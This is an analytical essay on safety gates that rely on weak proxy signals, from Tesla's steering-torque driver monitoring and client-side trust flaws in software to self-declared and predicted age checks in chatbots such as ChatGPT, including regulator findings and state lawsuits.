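# How engineers under deadline substitute convenient proxies for hard safety judgments

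## Safety gates and the signals they rely on

A safety gate is a point where a system or a team allows, blocks or escalates something based on the harm it might cause. People who build AI systems set up many of these gates. A chatbot's operator has to decide whether a user is old enough for a conversation, and a coding agent's developer has to decide which commands may run without human approval. The information used to make the decision is the gate's signal. Builders can rarely observe the dangerous property itself with the time and money they are willing to spend, so they use something easier to get, such as a stated age, a confidence score, a supplier's certificate or a word on a list. A signal that stands in for the property they need to judge is a proxy.

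Many proxies work well enough, but it is dangerous to settle a hard safety question with a convenient proxy that is inadequate for it, and a deadline may make that more tempting. Psychologists call the general habit attribute substitution, which means answering an easier question in place of a hard one. One of the best-documented examples comes from cars, where public investigators have examined the consequences crash by crash.

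### Driver monitoring in Tesla's Autopilot

Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, combines cruise control that keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead with Autosteer, which holds the car in its lane. It is a Level 2 system on the industry's scale of driving automation, which means the car steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road and takes over when the software fails. Safety depends on the driver's attention, so the car needs a way to detect whether the driver is watching the road.

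For years Tesla relied mainly on torque, the turning force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. If the car detected no force, it issued visual and audible warnings, according to KQED's *Apple Engineer Killed in Tesla Crash Was Playing Smartphone Game, NTSB Says*. Tesla told Consumer Reports that drivers who ignored the warnings lost the use of Autopilot. The torque signal was already available because the car has to detect a firm pull on the wheel to give up steering control.

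The monitor is a gate that can fail in two ways. A false pass lets a harmful case through, as when the car allows an inattentive driver to carry on. A false block stops a harmless case, as when an attentive driver with a light grip gets a warning or loses Autopilot.

On March 23, 2018, a Model X on Autopilot steered out of its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit a damaged crash barrier at about 71 mph. The driver died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates crashes and can recommend changes but not order them, reported the probable cause in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*. It found that the system had steered wrongly and that the driver had failed to respond, probably because he was distracted by a phone game and relied too much on Autopilot. The board named Tesla's ineffective monitoring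 of the driver as a contributing factor. A driver can handle the steering wheel without looking at the road, so the board considered torque on the wheel "a poor surrogate measure of driver engagement", as quoted in The Drive's *NTSB Blames Smartphone Use, Tesla's 'Completely Inadequate' Tech*. The board had asked six carmakers for a better method in 2017, and all but Tesla had replied by the time of the Mountain View findings in 2020.

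The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator that oversees recalls, moved more slowly. When the NTSB urged it to examine Autopilot for defects, NHTSA (2020) replied that it had not found such an investigation warranted. It opened one in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles, and eventually reviewed 956 crashes. It excluded about half because the data were too thin, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated. In 211 of the remaining 467 crashes, the front of the Tesla struck something in its path, and thirteen of those 211 were fatal.

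NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long before impact an engaged driver could have seen the hazard in 109 of these frontal crashes. In 59 it was five seconds or more, and in 19 of those at least ten. Across 135 incidents with usable records of the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Yet the drivers had crashed "despite fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria". These were false passes in the strict sense, because the gate worked as Tesla had built it and still passed the drivers.

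The evidence shows that the torque check passed inattentive drivers, with fatal results, but not what share of inattentive drivers it passed, because crash files leave out those who looked away and got home safely. NHTSA could not put a firm rate on the crashes either, because Tesla's cars report mostly those in which airbags or similar devices deploy, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. The same gap weakens Tesla's reply to Consumer Reports that its own data showed Autopilot users to be safer than drivers without assistance.

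Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles in December 2023, nearly every car it had sold in the United States. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), the company accepted that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", but said it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. Tesla's software update made alerts more prominent, added checks when a driver switches Autosteer on, and suspended Autosteer use for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention.

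This record documents the substitution but contains no evidence that a deadline caused it. Tesla entered "not reported" in the form's field for the cause of the defect, and neither agency attributes the choice of torque to a shortage of time. Tesla gave other reasons. In 2018 its chief executive, Elon Musk, dismissed eye tracking as "ineffective", and in 2021 the company cited privacy and Chinese law for leaving the cabin cameras off in its cars in China.

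Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the recalled cars by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but it remains unsettled whether the update works. NHTSA had opened an inquiry into that question in April 2024 with *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), which listed 20 further crashes. In August 2026 Chinese regulators found, as the NTSB had years before, that Tesla's existing monitoring could not adequately alert drivers whose gaze left the road. Tesla recalled 2,740,642 cars there to monitor drivers with the cabin camera as well as the torque sensor, according to Electrek's *Tesla (TSLA) recalls over 2 million cars in China* (2026). A month later US Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi pressed the Transportation Secretary over 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, according to Claims Journal's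 *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

### Four tests of an authoritative signal

An authoritative signal is one that may decide a safety question by itself. As a working definition, a signal is authoritative if it passes four tests: the party being checked cannot set it, someone has shown that it tracks the harm in this setting, it is current, and the consequences of its remaining errors are tolerable. A signal that fails any of these tests can still prompt a closer look or add weight to other evidence, but it should not settle the question alone.

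Torque fails as an independent signal because the driver being monitored produces it by hand. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that rates cars, checks whether a weight attached to the steering wheel will satisfy the hands-on requirement. A driver who can switch a safeguard off has much the same control as one who can set its signal. NHTSA's reasons for the 2024 inquiry included Tesla's own statement that owners must opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers can readily reverse it.

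How well a signal tracks the harm depends heavily on the setting. In an ordinary car, a driver who is steering correctly is usually watching the road, because otherwise the car would soon leave its lane. Autosteer keeps the car in its lane, so the driver can rest a hand on the wheel and look anywhere. The automation that made monitoring necessary therefore also made steering-wheel torque a worse guide to attention, and evidence from manual driving would not carry over. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reviews research showing that drivers using Level 2 systems look away from the road for longer and handle their devices more.

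A signal can also be accurate but out of date. In February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in San Antonio, Texas, hit a stationary Honda at nearly 75 mph, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was in BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 mode, and a camera was tracking its driver's eyes. In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, and at the infotainment screen the rest of the time. The next alert required five continuous seconds of looking away, and each glance restarted the count, so the software classed the driver as attentive until the impact. The camera read each glance correctly, but Ford's timer treated a fraction of a second of looking at the road as evidence of attention during the seconds that followed.

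A single accuracy figure cannot show whether a safety gate's errors are tolerable, because false passes and false blocks rarely do equal harm and often harm different people. In a driver-monitoring system, a needless chime annoys the driver, while a missed lapse of attention may kill a stranger in a stationary car.

### An age gate in numbers

Suppose a service for adults has 100,000 users, of whom 5,000 are minors. It asks people whether they are adults and admits those who answer yes. All the adults tell the truth, and 60% of the minors declare themselves adults. (The numbers are invented.)

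| | Declare themselves adults | Declare themselves minors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 95,000 | 0 | 95,000 |
| Minors | 3,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Total | 98,000 | 2,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 98,000 people the gate admits, 95,000 (about 97%) are adults. An engineer who checks whether declared adults are really adults will find the label nearly always right. But the service built the gate to stop minors, and the gate misses 3,000 of the 5,000 minors, or 60%.

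Both figures are correct, but the first mostly reflects how few minors there were. A service that admitted everybody would already have 95% adults, and the declaration adds about two percentage points. If only 1,000 of the 100,000 users were minors and they lied at the same rate, the share of real adults among declared adults would rise to 99.4%, but the gate would still miss 60% of the minors. That percentage rises as harmful cases get rarer, even if the gate doesn't improve. Harms are usually rare in safety work, so this mistake is easy to repeat. The first figure to ask for is the share of harmful cases that get through.

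A miss rate of 60% sounds bad, but whether it is intolerable depends on what the errors cost. Elementary decision theory supplies a rule. Let *p* be the probability that a case is harmful, given everything the gate knows about it. Allowing the case costs, on average, *p* times the cost of a false pass. Blocking it costs (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false block. The gate should therefore block when

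*p* × (cost of a false pass) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false block).

Among users who declare themselves adults, *p* is 3,000 out of 98,000, or about 3%, which is roughly 32 adults for every minor. Blocking the whole group makes sense only if admitting a minor is more than about 32 times as bad as turning away an adult. For a site that sells wine-tasting notes, it may not be that bad, and then the declaration is enough. If a service exposes minors to serious harm, admitting one could easily be a hundred or more times as bad as turning away an adult, and under the rule, the operator should not admit users based on their declaration.

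That need not mean shutting out 95,000 adults, because a gate can escalate instead, for instance by asking for stronger proof of age. Suppose the extra check is always right and burdens each user a tenth as much as a wrongful refusal would. The check is then worthwhile once admitting a minor is a little over three times as bad as refusing an adult, which is a much lower threshold than the one for refusing everyone with the same weak signal.

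The rule is hard to apply because it needs a value for *p*, and a team that has relied on a label has often never measured how many harmful cases carry the harmless label. It also requires putting the harm from a false pass and the harm from a false block on one scale, which involves a hidden judgment about whose losses count. The rule can still show a team the assumption already built into its gate. An operator who admits every declared adult in the example is acting as if a false pass were at most 32 times as harmful as a false block.

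### Whether every measurement is a proxy

One objection is that the criticism of torque as a proxy applies to every instrument. Nobody observes attention directly. A camera records where the eyes point, and a person can stare at the road while thinking of something else. An identity document that replaces a declared age is also a proxy. On this view, demanding the real thing would stop all engineering.

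The Ford crashes partly support the objection. Eight days after the San Antonio crash, another Mach-E in BlueCruise hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia and killed both their drivers. The eye-tracking data recorded the Ford driver as looking towards the windshield for the final five seconds. A cabin camera image showed a rectangular object in one of the driver's hands, near the top of the steering wheel, and investigators thought the driver was probably using a phone. They then put a test driver in a similar car with a phone in the same position. The software recorded every look at the phone as a look through the front windshield, so the better signal was still a proxy that produced false passes.

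But the NTSB did not conclude that torque and cameras are equally bad. It called Ford's use of both an improvement on torque alone, since the camera gives direct information about where the driver is looking, and then it asked for specific repairs. Some already exist elsewhere. Euro NCAP, the European crash-rating programme, requires a top-rated car to detect ten seconds of looking away within any thirty, and a glance at the road restarts the count only if it lasts two seconds. The San Antonio driver had looked away for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds and would have crossed that line, though nobody can tell whether a warning would have come early enough to matter. (Ford's system did issue alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, for longer single glances.)

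So the fault lies in relying on a signal more than the four tests support. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed its investigation, describes the defect in similar terms, finding that a weak system for keeping drivers engaged "was not appropriate for Autopilot's permissive operating capabilities". The same torque sensor might be adequate in a car that only occasionally nudged itself back into lane, where a driver who stopped steering would notice at once. Tesla used it to check that drivers were engaged in a car that could steer itself for long stretches and that, by NHTSA's account, invited more confidence than it deserved. A builder who finds such a mismatch can strengthen the signal or reduce what depends on it, and the second is sometimes easier.

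The objection is partly right, because showing that a signal tracks a harm requires measuring the harm, and that measurement will have errors of its own. NHTSA, for example, judged inattention indirectly, from how long a hazard was visible and how late the driver braked. Each measurement could be checked against another without end, so it is sensible to stop when the errors another check would remove are not worth the effort. A gate that guards against deaths warrants many checks before that point.

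### Goodhart's law

People often describe failures of this kind as examples of Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The law describes a measure that was informative at first but became unreliable because people aimed at it.

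A signal with too much authority can fail without decaying, because it may have been too weak from the first day. A driver who reads a message while resting a hand on the wheel out of habit can get a false pass from a torque sensor without trying to trick it, and the San Antonio driver was very probably just using the screen. One way to distinguish this problem from decay is to ask whether the signal would still fail if nobody were trying to satisfy it.

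Within weeks of Tesla switching on its cabin cameras in China for its more advanced driving features, drivers were mounting plastic doll heads near the rear-view mirror to pass for an attentive face, according to Electrek. One owner reportedly drove for half an hour behind a figurine of the actor Dwayne Johnson while eating sunflower seeds. The camera signal became less reliable because drivers learned how to fool it, so Tesla needs a camera that is harder to fool and will have to keep testing it as drivers find new tricks. The torque signal was weak from the start, and a study of where drivers look while their hands are on the wheel could have shown this before the first car was sold.

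## What software security learned about trusting the party being checked

Tesla owners who put a doll's head in front of the cabin camera supplied the evidence the car used to monitor them. Software engineers have dealt with the same problem for as long as computers have taken requests from strangers over a network. They have repeatedly made the mistake of letting a security decision depend on data that the other side controls.

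### Prices, logins and network addresses

Online shops provide a simple example. The shop's server sends an order form to the customer's browser, which later sends the completed form back. The server then needs the price of the item, and some programmers stored it in a hidden field that the browser returns but does not display. This was convenient because the price arrived with the order. But the form sits on the customer's computer, where the customer can change anything in it, so the shop was trusting customers not to alter the price. *CWE-602 Client-Side Enforcement of Server-Side Security*, from the code-scanning service SiteShadow, recommends that the server work out such values again and never rely on a price, a role or a "paid" status that the browser sends.

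Other programmers put the check itself in the browser. Many web pages run small programs that reject a malformed date or hide a button from people who aren't allowed to use it. The user can alter or bypass these programs, so the check is unreliable unless the server repeats it.

Login by network address was easier to justify. The remote-login program rlogin, which came with Berkeley's version of Unix in the 1980s, let an administrator list other machines as trusted. Users could log in from those machines without a password, because the server accepted the machine's address and the username it sent. This shortcut was tolerable in a department with a few large computers, each run by a known administrator, but became a bad one once anybody could connect their own computer to the network, because a machine's owner controls what it sends.

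MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a public catalogue of such weaknesses, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). One entry, *CWE-807*, covers products whose protection depends on an input that an untrusted party can change to bypass that protection. According to the entry, developers sometimes assume that nobody can alter a cookie, a hidden form field or an environment variable. A cookie is data that a site stores in the browser and receives back on later visits, and an environment variable is a setting that a program reads from the machine it runs on. MITRE advises that network addresses can be a useful part of a login scheme but should not be the only factor, because a sender can forge them.

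One of MITRE's examples is a medical records application. After a user enters a correct password, it stores a cookie that marks the browser as logged in, then shows the patient's history to any browser that has the cookie. The cookie expires after two hours, but whoever runs the browser can create the same cookie without a password. If the clinic had audited its logs before anyone tried this, it would have found that every browser with the cookie belonged to someone who had logged in. That result would have been very little evidence that the cookie was safe to trust, because it came only from honest users and a dishonest user could set the cookie too.

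MITRE's *CWE-602* describes a closely related weakness, client-side enforcement of server-side security. The client (the program on the user's side, such as a browser or a phone app) applies the protection, and the server relies on the client to have done so. In CWE-807, by contrast, the server makes the decision itself but relies on evidence that the other side can alter. MITRE illustrates CWE-602 with a server that has one command for logging in and another for changing an address. The official client sends the second only after the first succeeds, so tests with that client would not reveal that the server never checks the order.

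MITRE calls this "a fundamental design flaw", and it occurs well beyond web shops. OT:ICEFALL, a 2022 study that MITRE cites, reported 56 vulnerabilities in industrial control products from ten vendors, several of which left authentication to the client. Power and water utilities use such products. The error also keeps recurring. By July 2026 the vulnerability database behind GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* linked 285 recorded vulnerabilities to CWE-602. A GCVE record from January 2026 concerns a WordPress plugin that let the visitor's browser specify to the server which prize the visitor had won.

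Time pressure does not appear in these records. MITRE attributes CWE-807 to a false assumption, and blaming a deadline for a particular hidden price field is an inference.

### The evil bit

On 1 April 2003, the series that publishes the internet's technical standards carried a joke that illustrates the mistake of trusting the party being checked. *The Security Flag in the IPv4 Header* (Bellovin, 2003) starts from a real difficulty. Firewalls, which filter traffic between networks, struggle to distinguish malicious packets of data from merely unusual ones. "The problem is that making such determinations is hard", Bellovin wrote, and proposed that senders make them instead. Attackers would set a one-bit flag in each packet, the "evil bit", to 1, and everyone else would leave it at 0. Firewalls must drop every incoming packet marked 1 and must not drop any marked 0.

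Bellovin works out the joke's details in a serious tone. Computers inside a firewall must never set the bit, since it is "axiomatic" that all attackers are outside. People who scan other people's machines for benign research must leave it at 0. In the security section, he warns that everything depends on senders setting the bit properly. A developer of the FreeBSD operating system added support for the bit the same day, and someone soon posted the announcement, with the comment "lol", to the network operators' mailing list NANOG (2003).

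The proposal is a plain case of attribute substitution. It replaces the question of whether a packet is an attack with the question of whether its sender calls it one, which a firewall can answer with almost no work. Blocking packets marked 1, for attack, would be reasonable because hardly anyone has a reason to confess falsely, but a 0 is no evidence of safety because attackers would choose it as readily as everyone else. A label that people give themselves can therefore justify blocking something without its absence justifying letting it through, and the same applies to the annotations with which AI tools declare themselves harmless.

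### From fail-safe defaults to checks on the server

The main remedies are older than the web. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of them, fail-safe defaults, means that a system refuses access unless it has established permission. They credited E. Glaser with suggesting it in 1965.

Their argument for it is about mistakes more than attackers. An error in a mechanism that grants permission tends to make it refuse someone it should have admitted, and the error soon comes to light. If the mechanism instead looks for reasons to refuse, an error tends to let someone through, and nobody may notice. An adult wrongly turned away by an age gate will write to customer support, but a fourteen-year-old who gets through will not, so a team that adjusts its gate in response to complaints will probably make it more and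 more permissive.

Complete mediation, another of the eight, requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorised. To do that, it must reliably identify the source of each request, which rlogin could not do. Saltzer and Schroeder also advised scepticism towards proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. The cookie in the medical application is such a remembered result, and the programmer left it with the person being checked. Saltzer and Schroeder did not present the principles as absolute rules. A design that violates one deserves a careful review, which may find that the violation is unimportant.

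Thirty years later, in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005), the firewall designer Marcus Ranum complained that most of the industry did the opposite. Ranum attacked "default permit", the policy of allowing whatever nobody has forbidden, and "enumerating badness", the habit of listing known bad things to block them. A typical antivirus package recognised more than 75,000 viruses, and industry analysts estimated that between 200 and 700 new threats appeared every month. Ranum's own computer had about 30 legitimate programs, so Ranum argued that it would be easier to list those and let nothing else run.

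Ranum expected executives to object that a company's network is too complicated for anyone to know every application on it. Ranum answered that a technology chief who doesn't know what the technology is doing can't plan for capacity or disasters either. Ranum had applied the rule for a banking client, whose website passed on only requests that matched a complete list of correctly formed addresses, and reported that the site had held up well. This is one consultant's account, and there was no comparison site.

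The counting argument also requires the good things to be fewer and more stable than the bad ones. That is true of programs on an office computer. It is only partly true of the commands a coding agent may need, and it is false of the sentences people type to a chatbot, because nobody could list the acceptable ones in advance. Where the condition doesn't fully hold, lists of bad things still have some use. Coding Horror's *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, a commentary that largely endorses Ranum, accepts them as helpers for spot fixes but not as the primary defence.

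MITRE, which added CWE-807 to its catalogue in 2010, turned these principles into instructions for web developers. The server should keep sensitive data itself and repeat every security check that the client makes. If some data must be stored on the client, the server can attach a message authentication code, a short string that it computes from the data and a secret key. When the data come back, the server computes the string again, and any alteration produces a mismatch. Old but unaltered data would still pass, such as a price from last month's sale, unless the server also checked the date.

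Browser checks are still useful when the server makes the final decision. They give honest users quick feedback and save the server a little work. According to MITRE, an entry that reaches the server when the browser should have rejected it may also be a sign of an attack.

### What happened when Google removed the choice

All this advice works only if programmers remember to follow it on every page, even under deadline. Google has the best evidence on what happens when a company stops relying on programmers' memory.

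Much of what software security learned about this concerns cross-site scripting (XSS), a flaw in which a site inserts an outsider's text into a page in a way that makes visitors' browsers run it as code. Training and review at Google reduced these flaws but did not eliminate them. Kern (2025) concludes in *Safe Coding* that educating developers and hunting for bugs afterwards had not reduced such vulnerabilities to an acceptable level, and that responsibility should move from the individual developer to the programming language and its libraries.

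Wang, Bangert and Kern, in *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*, explain how Google did this for XSS in the browser:

1. Google extended its compilers, the programs that prepare code for use, to reject any code that calls the browser functions through which text can turn into running code.
2. Developers got replacement functions that do the same jobs but accept only values of special "safe" types. An ordinary piece of text does not qualify.
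3. Only certain library functions can create a value of a safe type, and they validate the text or neutralise anything in it that could run.

So if a program compiles, every value that reaches a dangerous function has come through an approved library function. A developer who needs something else can ask for an exemption, which security experts review before adding it to a central list. A safe type is a label, like the "logged in" cookie, but the programmer whose code is being checked cannot attach it by hand.

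The slides for Kern's talk *Preventing Security Bugs through Software Design* report that XSS bugs in one Google application fell from about 30 in 2011 to about zero from September 2013 onwards. Google has used a related browser mechanism, Trusted Types, since 2019. PortSwigger's *Google checks rise of DOM XSS with Trusted Types* quotes a Google engineer who had observed no XSS of the targeted kind in the applications that had moved to it. In a submission to NIST, the US standards agency, Google said that running the approach takes only about a dozen full-time security engineers for more than ten thousand developers.

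Google reported these figures about its own products, and they compare only before and after, so other improvements may have contributed. But greater care by programmers can't easily explain a drop to nearly zero that lasts for years, especially since bugs had kept appearing steadily despite earlier appeals for care.

Android, Google's phone operating system, offers a second test with a different flaw. Memory-safety errors occur when a program reads or writes memory it should not touch, and attackers can often exploit them to take control of a device. In the languages C and C++, programmers must avoid these errors themselves. Rust, a newer language, prevents most of them through its compiler and automatic checks while the program runs. Android's developers have written more and more of their new code in Rust.

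Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and 85 in 2022, according to ThreatDown, and the number has since dropped below 50 (The Hacker News, 2025). Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% to 24% of all Android vulnerabilities over six years. In 2025 their share went below 20% for the first time, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). The drop in the absolute number is better evidence than the drop in share, because a share can also shrink when other flaws multiply. Other flaws remain. Android's November 2026 updates fixed more than 200 vulnerabilities, including a critical flaw that let attackers run code remotely without any action by the user, according to *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). Arghire does not break the total down by cause, so the total can't be used to update the 2025 share.

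Vander Stoep also compares Rust directly with C and C++. Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical figure for Android's C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. The Rust estimate rests on a single bug, but even if Google had missed four others, the rate would be only 1 per million, a thousandth of the older figure. A more serious doubt is that people may not have searched the newer code as thoroughly as the old.

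Google caught that one bug before any public release. It was in "unsafe" Rust, the roughly 4% of the code where programmers may perform operations that the compiler cannot verify. Android's memory allocator would have prevented anyone from exploiting the bug. A second layer of defence was worth having because the safer language still allowed unverified operations.

For teams short of time, the figures on speed may matter most. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and developers had to withdraw medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size from overlapping groups of developers, but the choice of language wasn't random, and the Rust projects may have been easier. Even so, there is no sign in these figures that the safer method slowed Android down.

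### How far the lesson carries over to AI

The security experience applies most directly where the party being checked can supply false information. A minor who claims to be an adult is doing what the customer who edited the hidden price field did, and a tool's description of itself as read-only may also be false. As in software security, builders should take the deciding information from a source that the checked party cannot write to, and refuse or escalate if it is missing. Several controls for AI agents already follow this pattern.

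Even here, the builder of an AI service has a harder job than the shopkeeper. A shop can look up its prices because it set them. A chatbot's operator has no table of its users' ages, let alone their intentions, and has to get that information from someone else, which costs money and reduces users' privacy. Google's solution is even harder to copy. Its compiler could enforce safety because engineers had defined "safe" precisely, for instance as text that had passed through a particular function, and nobody has an equally precise definition of a harmless answer.

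The analogy is weaker where nobody lies and the signal measures the wrong thing. Authentication can establish where a signal came from and whether anyone has altered it, but not whether it tracks the harm. Even if Tesla had protected every reading from its steering-wheel sensor with a message authentication code and checked each one on its own servers, the driver could still have been looking at a phone.

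Saltzer and Schroeder justified fail-safe defaults by the likelihood of honest mistakes. Refusing by default helps when evidence is missing, but how well it works depends on what evidence counts as permission. Autopilot already required positive evidence that the driver was engaged, and a hand on the wheel was enough to provide it.

The two situations also call for different tests. If nobody is trying to deceive the gate, the error rate from a realistic trial should hold in use as long as the setting stays the same. If people are trying to deceive it, the trial has to include them, and the team has to repeat it as those people learn. Driver-monitoring cameras need both tests, since a trial with cooperative drivers can reveal that the software mistakes looking at a phone for looking at the road, but not that a doll's head will fool it.

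## Labels that users and tools give themselves

Self-reported labels are easy to fake because the person, program or model being examined writes them. Fooling a cabin camera takes more effort, since the driver needs a prop such as a doll's head. Builders still rely on self-reported labels. Chatbot operators have used them to tell adults from children, and the programs that run AI agents use them to decide which actions need a human's approval. A model's statements about its own situation are also self-reported labels.

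### Asking users how old they are

The simplest age gate is self-declaration, in which the service asks for a date of birth or a tick beside "I am over 18" and acts on the answer. It is nearly free, needs no documents and never turns away an honest adult. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), ChatGPT applied teen safeguards to users who gave an age under 18 when they signed up. A fifteen-year-old could avoid them by entering an earlier year of birth.

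Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, does not let services that allow pornography rely on users to state their own age. These services must use "highly effective" age assurance, meaning a check that correctly determines whether a user is a child. Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* (2024) lists seven methods that can meet this standard, including facial age estimation, matching a face to an identity document, and credit card checks. It also lists methods that cannot meet it, including self-declaration, debit cards, and terms of service that forbid children to join.

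A signal can be hard to fake and still be useless as an age check. A child cannot invent a debit card, because a bank has to issue it, but banks issue debit cards to children too. Credit cards are a better check because British lenders give them only to adults.

Ofcom requires any age-check method to be accurate in laboratory tests, robust in real conditions (including against tricks that children could easily find), reliable, and fair to different groups of users. To be reliable, a method must, among other things, use evidence from a trustworthy source. When users declare their own age, the only source is the user, who may have a reason to lie.

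Nobody can count the false declarations from a service's own records, because a false date of birth looks just like a true one, so estimates have to come from outside. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) examined four social media services that ask users their age and then use software to work out who has lied. Ofcom estimated how many children used each service and compared that with the number of users the service had placed under its child protections. Some services' figures were consistently lower, which suggests that they were treating many children as adults. Part of the gap may come from people who browse without logging in, since Ofcom's estimates included them and the services' figures generally did not.

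### Predicting age from behaviour

In January 2026 OpenAI began using a model to estimate whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. The model considers how long the account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and the age the person stated. It may also consider general topics of conversation, according to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. If the model mistakes an adult for a teenager, the adult keeps the account with restrictions, and can remove them by proving their age to Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both.

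The restricted version became its own product on 18 August, though not a separate app or model. ChatGPT automatically places people in it if the system estimates that they are under 18 or if they state an age between 13 and 17, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) describes it as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that ChatGPT turns on for those accounts.

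Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, said it would remove open-ended chats for everyone under 18 from 24 November 2025. The Kentucky Attorney General notes this in a complaint that accuses the company of lacking effective age verification. A ban makes the accuracy of the age signal more important, because a minor who passes for an adult still gets the chats the company wanted to withhold.

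Behaviour is harder to fake than a date of birth, at least for a child who doesn't know what the software looks for. It is less clear how well behaviour tracks age. Neither OpenAI's launch announcement nor its help page gives an error rate. Ofcom left behavioural inference off its list of capable methods for lack of evidence, and after comparing the four social media services it repeated its "long-standing, serious doubts" about some of these models. Ofcom did not study chatbots, where a long conversation may well reveal more about a person's age than scrolling through videos.

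Prediction software also needs to observe a user's activity for a while before it can estimate the user's age, and a child can use the service in the meantime. Ofcom therefore expects services that rely on inference to protect every user they have not determined to be an adult, including users who have declared themselves over 18. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this kind of fail-safe default.

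OpenAI similarly says it defaults to the safer version of ChatGPT when it is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media, tested this with accounts it had registered as adults. None of them switched to the teen version over many days of repeated testing, even when the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

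That result does not measure the share of real teenagers the system misses. The testers may not have used ChatGPT when or how a teenager would, and the Youth AI Safety Institute does not give the number of accounts in its summary. The institute also takes money from industry, including makers of some products it evaluates, though it says it keeps full editorial independence. Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with a cautious default. Someone who admits to being 13 gives up access by doing so, like an attacker who sets the evil bit to 1, so a gate can act on that admission at little risk. Some adults will type the same words in a story or a joke, but they can correct the mistake with a selfie.

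Even when a teenager is in the right version, its safeguards can fail. The institute also opened more than a dozen new accounts linked to parent accounts and used them to explicitly discuss suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. No parent account received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics.

### What the states allege about OpenAI's age checks

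Several American states have sued over the matter, beginning with Florida in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General alleges that ChatGPT has tens of thousands of users under 13 in the state. The complaint also alleges that the free version has no age verification and that the paid version asks for an age without verifying it, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. In a reply quoted by KRDO, OpenAI said that it has an age prediction tool and gives the more protective version to users whose age it is unsure of. Both accounts could be accurate, because predicting a user's age is different from verifying it, and the dispute is partly about which of the two a company owes to children.

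Eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. A secondary charge is that the company collected and used children's data without proper consent and without taking appropriate steps to assess whether users were children. The states also attack the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app, which they treat as part of a façade of safety. If they are right, these ratings were also self-reported labels, which the company wrote and parents read.

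OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company added that "no system can be perfect" and that it would keep working with experts on further safeguards.

Oregon followed on 17 November with a suit for $2.035 billion in Multnomah County Circuit Court, according to the state Department of Justice's announcement, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026). The state's most specific allegation about the age gate is that OpenAI, which accepts users from the age of 13 if a parent or guardian agrees, often fails to confirm that agreement, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). Without confirmation, the company is relying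 on the child's claim that a parent agreed.

Oregon also alleges that teenagers can easily bypass the safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens and that the product did not alert parents when a young user asked about suicide or self-harm. The Youth AI Safety Institute had published a similar finding six weeks earlier, so the allegation about alerts may not be independent evidence. OpenAI did not immediately respond to OPB, which cited the company's earlier statements that keeping communities safe is a "top priority".

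Time pressure appears in this litigation only as a general allegation. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the October complaints allege that OpenAI rushed from one model release to the next with insufficient safety testing. That allegation concerns the models, so attributing weak age checks to deadlines would be an inference.

### The case against stronger checks

A service cannot identify minors without also checking adults, so every stronger age check burdens people who have done nothing wrong. The usual objections are that these checks invade adults' privacy, mistake some adults for children and shut out those who cannot prove their age.

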